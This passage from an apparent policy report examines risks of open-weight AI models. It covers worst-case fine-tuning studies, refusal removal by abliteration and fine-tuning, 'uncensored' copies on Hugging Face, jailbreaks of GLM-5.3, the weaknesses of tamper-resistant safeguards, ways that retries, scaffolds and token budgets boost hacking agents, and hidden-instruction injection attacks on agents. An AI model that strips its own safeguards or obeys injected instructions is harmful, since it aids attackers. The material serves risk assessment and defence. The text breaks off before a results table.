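OpenAI says it adopted nine recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and zero of one on mitigation. The difference may be an urgent request that METR considered partly met but did not count in the table.

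That request was for clear criteria for High, and their absence is the most serious gap in the published evidence. METR had concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert level. A model that passed this test as well might have counted as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or the reasoning behind them, and it describes the final decision as a holistic judgement. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far o3 was below High.

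METR also notes that the assumptions about the attacker don't cover someone who builds on another group's retraining. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss at great expense for a legitimate purpose and publish the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights and benefit from a budget far larger than their own.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Almost a year later, Thinking Machines, another American developer, reported a worst-case study. It published the weights of its model Inkling on July 15, 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, would follow after testing, and they came out two weeks later.

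Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 31, 2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out Inkling's worst-case capabilities, along with two other kinds of test. The company's own tests covered knowledge and practical skill in dangerous fields, misuse of the model as an agent, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organizations also tested the model before release. FAR.AI tested it on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and evaluation awareness, Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users.

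The company concluded from all this that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. Readers can't check the most important part of that conclusion from the published numbers. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" for estimating what the model could do without its safeguards, but gives no biology or hacking scores for them. It also doesn't mention further training in either field, which was the second half of OpenAI's method.

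The safety scores in the card come from the released model. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, which tests resistance to requests for dangerous help, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, another test of refusals. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists 71.6% on FORTRESS and 98.4% on StrongREJECT for the smaller model. Neither card gives these scores for the fine-tuned variants.

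In other ways the Inkling assessment was broader than OpenAI's. The outside testers could use the model itself, while METR had only reviewed a method. The company also asked whether Inkling might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, even if it was no more capable than its rivals. That was a sensible question for this pair of models, because an assessment of only the stronger one would miss how much cheaper Inkling-Small is to run. Inkling and Inkling-Small score 41 and 40 on a general index of ability, but a compressed Inkling needs four Nvidia B300 chips, compared with one for a compressed Inkling-Small.

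Thinking Machines has since made more use of the period before it publishes a model's weights. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a successor on November 5 as a hosted model. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Because the testing comes first, a bad result can still stop the weights from being published.

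### Releases without a worst-case study

Casper and colleagues surveyed the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. They took the most downloaded family from each of ten organizations, as of October that year. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests under tampering. The reports for the other nine did not mention any:

- Alibaba's Qwen3
- DeepSeek-R1
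- Google's Gemma 3
- Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano
- IBM's Granite 3.3
- Microsoft's Phi-4
- LG's EXAONE-Deep
- GSAI-ML's Llada-8B
- Z.AI's GLM-4.5

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of these developers may have run such tests without reporting them. The lack of reported results could also reflect immature methods. Whatever the reason, outsiders had no worst-case result for nine of the ten families. According to CFG, developers also have no shared standards to guide release decisions.

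Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) covers a fairly small open-weight model for programming. Meta is unusually frank about leaving out malicious fine-tuning, which it did on the assumption that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models. That assumption is hard to defend for published weights, because non-experts can download a version that an expert has modified. Meta intends to explore malicious fine-tuning in future assessments.

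Meta's tests also show how omitting worst-case fine-tuning can make results harder to interpret. Its model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges in at most ten attempts each, while gpt-oss-120b solved 11, Qwen3-Coder 10 and Llama 4 Maverick 7. But some answers only described how to solve a challenge instead of solving it. Meta suspected that safety training was the cause and saw several such answers from gpt-oss-120b, which had never refused on OpenAI's own hacking tests. gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard challenges. Testing a version trained not to refuse would have helped to show whether it lacked the ability or was held back by its safety training.

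Z.AI has moved somewhat closer to worst-case testing since GLM-4.5. In their joint framework, Z.AI and Concordia AI call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had selected security partners test its later model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They don't say whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning.

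Newer models have overtaken all the 2025 models that OpenAI and Meta used for comparison. Inkling's model card uses none of them and compares Inkling with successors such as Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In that table, GLM 5.2 scores 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working at a command line, not far behind OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol at 89.5%. The skill it tests is close to the general competence that gpt-oss lacked when hacking practice failed to improve it, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to how the same practice would affect a current model.

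The importance of refusals can also vary between models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in either area during that evaluation. Anti-refusal training would add little for such a model, so a worst-case study would have to concentrate on training it in the dangerous skills.

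## Changes outsiders make to the weights after release

A worst-case study is a developer's guess at what other people will do with its model. After release, outsiders actually alter the weights. They can remove refusals, which lets the model use abilities it already has, or add capability, which means training it to do something it did badly or not at all. These changes differ so much in cost that a developer whose model scores low on a test needs to know whether the score reflects refusals or a lack of skill.

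### What it costs to remove refusals or add skills

Outsiders can easily remove a model's refusals. A Financial Times journalist stripped them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, using a program called Heretic, according to the law firm Akerman. The best-known technique, abliteration, edits the weights directly and needs no training. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples also works. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips can apply either method to models with up to about 300 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

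Outsiders can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can have this effect, so a company that retrains a model for customer service might unknowingly publish a version that refuses fewer harmful requests.

Adding capability takes suitable data, someone who knows how to train models, and more computing power than removing refusals does. OpenAI tested what an attacker with a seven-figure budget could do with gpt-oss, and the model's hacking scores hardly changed. There is also less evidence that outsiders add capability than that they remove refusals. Casper and colleagues mention variants that people fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Uploaders also advertise models for offensive hacking, but the advertisements don't show whether anyone taught the models new skills or only removed their refusals.

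### How much refusals hide in larger models

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit FAR.AI, measured in 2025 how much dangerous ability refusals were covering up. They defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the model's score on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so models rarely refuse to answer them. The compliance rate is the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with. The safety gap is accuracy multiplied by compliance rate for a copy stripped of its safeguards, minus the same product for the released version.

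The researchers tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards by abliteration or fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The gap grew with model size.

The formula suggests why the gap is wider for more capable models. Suppose a small model gets 30% of the questions right, a large one gets 70% right, and stripping raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both. The gap is 0.24 for the small model and 0.56 for the large one, even though their refusals were equally strong and equally easy to remove. As models learn more, a test of the released version therefore understates the danger by more, unless refusal training becomes harder to undo.

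The measure is crude. A model that knows nothing and never refuses would score 0.25 by guessing among four answers. The study also measured accuracy and compliance on different questions, and a model that agrees to help may give useless advice. Dombrowski and colleagues chose this proxy because a public set of real weapons questions with expert answers would itself be dangerous. They used models from 2024 and tested answers to questions rather than the work of agents.

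### Altered models at work as agents

In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether removing refusals makes an agent better at hacking. They paired each of four downloadable models with a copy that somebody else had altered to refuse less. Each agent worked in a sandbox on 30 small security tasks, such as finding a planted flaw, showing that it could be triggered, or checking that a patch fixed it. The two models in each pair had the same scaffold, tools and budget, and each ran every task five times, for 150 runs per model.

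| Model | Success rate, released version | Success rate, altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% (1 run) | 14.0% (21 runs) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% (16 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% (8 runs) | 2.0% (3 runs) |

The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, got worse because its altered copy couldn't follow the format for calling tools, so it failed as an agent regardless of what it was willing to do. No version of any model solved the hard tasks, which were triggering a flaw and verifying a patch.

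Neither the original nor the altered version of Gemma 31B refused in any run, so the transcripts don't support the idea that refusals explain the Gemma results. The altered Gemma copies also did better on ordinary coding tasks unrelated to security. David and Gervais warn that the alterations may have changed more than refusals, since editing or compressing the weights can also affect general performance. The study shows that altered copies can perform much better or much worse than the originals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of refusals.

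An attacker can download several altered copies and keep whichever works best without knowing why the others fail, so the broken Llama copy offers no protection if a Gemma copy works. The cause matters more to testers, who may mistake a damaged agent for a harmless one. A developer that strips the refusals from a private copy should therefore check that the copy can still call tools and write ordinary code.

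### Altered copies on public platforms

Outsiders alter models on a large scale. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face hosted over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. By July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) in the online publication Transformer. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had already described a growing population of such models after examining 8,608 repositories on the site.

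These are counts of uploads, and one original can have many near-identical copies. Downloads are a better sign of demand, though still not a count of users. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

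The altered copies appear soon after the originals:

- Weidmann said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.
- The Chinese developer Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, 2026. On November 11 Stokel-Walker reported that a Hugging Face user was already advertising an "unrestricted" version.
- Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The next month, as Gizmodo reported, a start-up called Abliteration launched a product built on it with many of the usual safeguards removed, and promoted it for offensive hacking.

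Z.AI's security partners had two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before the company published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Any findings about its refusals described the version in circulation for a few weeks at most. Findings about its hacking skill stayed accurate for longer, because the model keeps that skill when outsiders remove its refusals.

Many attackers wouldn't have needed an altered copy of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI. Removing the model's restrictions had a similar effect. Stokel-Walker reports that it then complied with every harmful request in Anthropic's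 tests.

The user who advertised the unrestricted Kimi model says that one altered copy of GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. But Tech Against Terrorism found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" in a pilot benchmark of abliterated versions of several models, according to a July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

Hugging Face could make these copies harder to find, but it has done so only occasionally. In early October it took down a GLM-5.3 copy that the same user had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another of that user's altered GLM-5.3 models stayed up, though people must accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. Weidmann says removing refusals merely "turns a model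 into an answering machine". Security teams have legitimate uses for such a model, since refusals can block authorized tests of their own systems. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone a model with the refusals already removed.

### Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

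Some researchers have tried to build models with refusals or gaps in knowledge that later training cannot easily undo. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any such safeguard. The realistic aim is to make harmful retraining take more effort. A claim that a safeguard is durable is therefore about how much effort it takes to break, and it depends on which attacks the researchers tried.

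The attacks used to test tamper-resistant safeguards have often been too weak. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues re-examined two methods, TAR and RepNoise, whose designers had presented them as tamper-resistant. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude from this that small changes in training settings can be enough to remove such safeguards, so they built automatic tuning of those settings into their toolkit.

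Later defences have been little better. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two attacks got around recent ones, though the attacks needed few resources and no fine-tuning. The designers had prepared for attackers who retrain the model. The paper proposes a defence that lowers the success rate of one of the attacks. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that it could modify every one to bypass its protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

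Neither a failed attack nor a low capability score shows what a better-equipped attacker could do. Developers should therefore treat a safeguard's reported durability as provisional until people with an incentive to break the safeguard have tried.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. With data filtering, developers try to keep it out by removing documents on a subject before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of what it knows. An attacker who removes refusals from a filtered model should gain little, because the model knows less about the subject. The attacker has to add the missing capability instead, which takes more effort.

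The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), by O'Brien and colleagues. They filtered biological-threat material out of a language model's pretraining data in several stages, using less than 1% as much computing as the training itself. The filter also discarded many harmless documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing the effect took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, or 305 million tokens, and that filtering has resisted tampering better than any other safeguard so far. Methods applied after pretraining took orders of magnitude less fine-tuning to undo.

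That is a large relative advantage, but the absolute cost is low. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 7 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in roughly nine hours, and renting it would cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right text may be harder than paying for the computing, although text filtered out of public web pages is still on the web. An agent with a browser can also look up what was filtered out.

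*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tests whether later training can undo data filtering in models that learn from protein sequences rather than ordinary text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the pretraining data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at viral proteins and stayed as good at others. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families then restored almost all of the lost performance, though larger models needed more computing. The researchers fine-tuned on exactly the data that the filter had removed, and an attacker might not have that data.

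*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection. A model that never saw a set of documents contains no information about those particular documents, but it may still know enough related science to learn their contents quickly. Leaving the documents out therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will be slow. The paper also reports that an unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* became about as slow to retrain as the filtered one after a change that took little compute. The change was to the model's parameterization, the way its weights are expressed. The paper concludes that filtering may therefore add little or no tamper resistance. If so, some of the 10,000 steps reflected how the weights were set up rather than how much the model had to learn. Filtering would still help against people who only remove refusals,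 because the knowledge would be missing until someone trained it in.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further than filtering. It interleaves ordinary pretraining on filtered data with steps that make the model worse at medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge in the experiment. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. Twenty times nine hours is about a week on one chip, which would deter a casual user more than a criminal group. The method is also new, so there has been little time to test it against the kind of attack that defeated earlier defences.

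Results also depend on what developers try to filter out. Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, conclude that filtering has worked for entire scientific domains, but not for narrower scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss, for instance, had little effect. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering would work for hacking, because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that such dual-use material is hard to filter well, but still favours filtering over current safeguards added after pretraining. It suggests that the developer of a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. A developer that publishes weights can do the same, as long as it publishes only the filtered version.

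### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Moonshot tried to remove hacking skill from a leading open-weight model in October 2026. Its announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws rose steadily as that training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish, and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

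Moonshot then compared that version with one trained without the removal. The in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

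| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material removed | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material kept | 90.5% |

Moonshot is one of the few developers to publish the effect of removing hacking data from a model's training, and the effect was modest. K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement evidently came from training that Moonshot kept, such as general coding. This supports the worry that developers can't separate hacking from ordinary programming skill just by sorting the data.

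A persistent attacker could also make up the difference by trying again. By the pass@k formula, which assumes independent attempts, the released model would succeed on a single attempt about 43% of the time, compared with 54% for the other version. A fourth attempt would raise the released model's chance of success to 89%, and a fifth to 94%. Extra attempts would probably help less in practice, but a 9.5-point difference is not much of a barrier to someone working on a private machine.

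The removal matters more for marginal risk. Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to advance the overall frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. Among the downloadable models in the table, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to below it. Going by Moonshot's own test, someone who could already download V4.1-Flash therefore gained no stronger tool for this task, as long as the reduction lasts.

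Neither Constantin nor Maier mentions a test of whether it does. The *Deep Ignorance* figures are a poor guide, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before pretraining, while Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on a model that could already solve a third of these tasks. An attacker would therefore be extending a skill the model already has. A test would involve training the released weights on security tasks like the ones Moonshot removed and measuring how much training it takes to return the score to 90.5%. Moonshot could do this most easily, since it already has the tasks.

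## How scaffolds, tools and computing budget change results

People who download a model can get more out of it without retraining it. They can let it try again, run it for longer, put it in another scaffold or give it different tools. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, May 2025) measured how much a hacking agent improves when someone makes such changes with less than $36 of computing.

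### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

The attacker in the study has the model, a little computing power and a way to check whether an attack has worked, but no human expert or stronger model to help. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because success is usually obvious. The agent has either got into the system or it hasn't. They tested five methods:

| Method | What the attacker does | When |
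|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Restarts the agent on the same task until a run succeeds | During the attack |
| Longer runs | Raises the number of steps allowed in one run | During the attack |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model read its last failed run and rewrite its instructions | During the attack |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs at practice tasks | Beforehand |
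| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the scaffold, and keeps the versions that do best in practice | Beforehand |

Of the five methods, only self-training changes the weights. A customer of a hosted model could try the other four, though the provider might notice hundreds of attempts at the same break-in.

The agent combined Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, with an existing scaffold for hacking challenges. The main challenges came from a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues dropped 10 unsolvable ones, used 54 for practice and held back 36 for the test. The attacker could use one Nvidia H100 chip for eight hours.

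In a single run of up to 20 steps, the unimproved agent solved 58% of the test challenges on average. Prompt refinement worked best, raising this to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. It beat plain repetition even though it needed only one extra call to the model per attempt. Longer runs also helped, until the agent got stuck repeating the same command.

Self-training worked with only 33 successful runs as training data. After five passes over these runs, the model beat the original at every number of attempts allowed. After ten passes, its attempts had become too similar, so extra attempts helped it less.

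The 40% figure compares an agent that gets many attempts with one that gets a single attempt, so part of the gain comes from the extra attempts. This doesn't matter to an attacker, but a developer whose test already allowed five or ten attempts should expect a smaller gain over its own score.

### What another attempt is worth

The formula for pass@k given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^k, requires the true success rate p, which testers don't know. They can run the agent n times, count the successes c, and estimate

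pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the probability that k runs chosen at random from the n all failed. Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times. If two of those runs succeed, pass@1 is 1 − 10/12, or about 17%. There are 792 ways to choose five runs from 12, and 252 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 252/792, or about 68%. Putting 17% into the simpler formula would give only 60%, because that formula treats the observed rate as exact and gives estimates that are too low on average. Testers then average the result over all tasks.

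An attacker benefits from five attempts only if each one starts from the same point. This is possible when the target is a program copied to the attacker's own machine, because the agent can reset it any number of times. If a login page locks the account after several wrong passwords, or a website blocks the attacker's address after a suspicious query, the agent can't start over. In such cases k is 1, and the 68% drops back to 17%. Prompt refinement also stops working, because it depends on being able to fail and start again.

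The attacker can still improve the agent beforehand through self-training or workflow refinement, practicing on a copy of the target. Both methods take more computing, so an attacker with a small computing budget can improve the agent less. However, an attacker who doesn't mind which company gets hacked can make a hundred attempts by targeting a hundred companies that run the same software, and locking the agent out of one company doesn't protect the others.

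### Longer runs and bigger budgets

Wei and colleagues never allowed a run of more than 30 steps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, went much further. The researchers, all at the UK's AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. They used one simple scaffold, which let the agent submit several answers and replaced old steps with a summary when the record grew too long. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, they compared the results with those at the largest budget that evaluators typically use:

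| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

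Larger budgets produce small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, partly because evaluators already use large budgets on those benchmarks. On HealthBench, however, even 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

AI agents perform much better at hacking when they have larger token budgets. On 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that for about 8% of the cyber tasks, agents succeeded only with more than 10 million tokens. According to UK AISI, no model finished the cyber range "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted two cyber ranges, and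 multiplying the budget by a given factor added roughly the same amount of progress each time, with no sign of a plateau.

Larger token budgets do not always help much. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model, labelled Model E, gained almost nothing from much larger budgets on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Its gains slowed sharply after about 150,000 tokens. A weak model may run out of useful approaches to try. McFadyen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they examined on The Last Ones, stopped improving early.

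Newer models usually make better use of a large token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that they solve harder tasks and succeed at them more often, but don't save tokens as consistently. A developer that keeps the same token limit from one model to the next will therefore tend to underestimate each new model by more than the last. The provider of a hosted model can limit how much each customer uses, but someone running published weights can continue for as long as they can pay for the hardware.

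Whoever runs an agent must decide whether to spend the computing budget on one long run or several shorter ones. Splitting the budget ten ways raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on SWE-Bench Pro only from 67% to 70%. The benefit was smaller for newer models, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench when its budget was split. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests four agent systems with up to 100 million tokens. At smaller budgets, several of them gained more from continuing a run than from starting afresh. At the largest budgets, all four gained more from starting afresh, on average across the benchmarks. An attacker with plenty of money would probably do best with several long runs.

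A larger computing budget may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents solved more Cybench challenges as they used more compute. On BOTS v1, a defensive test in which agents investigate security data, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek agents. When agents used more compute on this test, they often ran further searches after missing the important clue. These results come from one offensive and one defensive benchmark, so the pattern may not hold in general.

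### Why OpenAI gained so little

The Princeton result seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, in which extra elicitation beyond fine-tuning on hacking challenges added no more than four percentage points. Part of the gap comes from comparing a relative gain with percentage points, but a 40% relative gain on 58% is still about 23 points, far more than four.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how the two teams treated repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues included the effect of repeated attempts in their gain, while OpenAI estimated it separately and expected more attempts to improve results only very slowly.

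Retrying helps most with easier tasks, which the agent can already do some of the time. If an agent solves a high-school challenge in 30% of runs, ten independent attempts raise its chance of solving it at least once to 97%. If it solves a professional challenge in 0.5% of runs, ten attempts raise that chance only to about 5%.

Another difference is that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent before the study began, while Qwen2.5-32B-Coder was an older model designed mainly for writing code. The older model therefore had more weaknesses that simple additions to the scaffold could fix. This explanation fits AISI's finding that newer models gain less from splitting a budget into parallel attempts, although the models in that finding were all hosted.

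Developers can't safely rely on either figure to adjust a new model's score. Adding 40% could be too little if the model can make good use of 50 million tokens, or far too much if the test already allowed many long attempts. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and showing that it has.

### Changing the scaffold

The same weights can get quite different scores in different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL, so changing the scaffold made about twice as much difference to Opus 4.5's score as the gap between the best and worst of the six.

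Zhang and colleagues took these scores from a public leaderboard by the company Morph while collecting cases to support an argument. A product like Claude Code doesn't always do better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with METR's own scaffolds, one of which is a very simple loop. Neither product appeared to beat METR's scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 on the length of task the model could complete, measured in human working time.

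The broadest comparison is *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group from conflicting files, for a total of 53,100 runs. The scaffolds' average scores were all between 42.9% and 45.2%. The OpenClaw Foundation led the study, and its own scaffold scored highest, by a hundredth of a point.

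The averages conceal a pattern in the individual scores. The three downloadable models all did best in Claude Code, where OpenAI's models did worst:

| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (downloadable) | 30.2% (Codex) | 39.2% (Claude Code) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (downloadable) | 34.1% (Codex) | 43.8% (Claude Code) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (downloadable) | 18.2% (Hermes) | 23.4% (Claude Code) |
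| GPT-6 Astra (hosted) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 65.3% (Pi) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (hosted) | 53.2% (Claude Code) | 64.7% (Hermes) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored nine points lower in Codex than in another scaffold, so a tester who used only Codex would have underestimated what any user could achieve by switching. The amount of reasoning made an even bigger difference for this model, whose score rose from 28.9% at the lowest setting to 43.1% at the highest.

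Scaffolds can make a much bigger difference to small models, which matter here because they run on ordinary computers. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tests a scaffold of the same name, designed for models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.821 out of 1 with Mingbird and 0.271 with the best of three other scaffolds. With those three, 53 of its 54 runs ended within two minutes, although each was allowed at least 90. In most of them, the model had quit or never properly started. Mingbird checks the files the agent has produced and does not let it finish if something is missing. In a separate experiment, switching off most of these checks lowered the score by 0.152 points. Wang and Huang wrote both the scaffold and the tasks, so the gap might be narrower elsewhere. But the abandoned runs show how a poor scaffold could lead a tester to wrongly conclude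 that a model is harmless.

Hardy and colleagues measured inter-scaffold reliability, which is how similar the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would be under two randomly chosen scaffolds. With a very large number of tasks, it equals V / (V + X), the earlier formula for a test with one scaffold, where V reflects lasting differences between models and X reflects how much better some models work with particular scaffolds.

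A value of 1 means that every scaffold ranks the models in the same order. Across benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85. At 0.85, X would be less than a fifth of V, and at 0.15 it would be almost six times V. Most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so the individual estimates are rough.

Hardy and colleagues also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score. Suppose Heron solves 12 of its 40 hacking tasks with each of two scaffolds, but only seven tasks are in both sets. Someone who tries both scaffolds can then get Heron to solve 17 tasks. A developer that looked only at the two totals would think the choice of scaffold made no difference.

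### Changing only the tools

Scaffold comparisons usually change the instructions, tools and surrounding software at once. Koc and colleagues caution that their results can't show which of these causes a difference.

A few results isolate the effect of tools. Zhang and colleagues report that WarpGrep, a helper that searches code for the agent, raised several models' scores on SWE-bench Pro by just over two points. Removing tools can also help. In another of their examples, the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. The effect also depends on the task. In OpenAI's study, a browser helped gpt-oss with biology questions but barely helped it hack.

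Tools can affect conduct as well as skill. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested agents in a simulated bank. In one set-up, the agent was given the bank's rules, and in another it had to look them up with a search tool. Agents broke the rules in 10.3% of cases when the search returned a relevant rule and in 17.1% when it didn't.

Users can also connect tools and extensions that other people write, and that may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, simulated such attacks, with real internet access switched off. Each of their 128 cases combined an ordinary job with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent would come across, such as an extension, a web page or a configuration file. They ran four open-weight models in three scaffolds and counted how often the attack succeeded:

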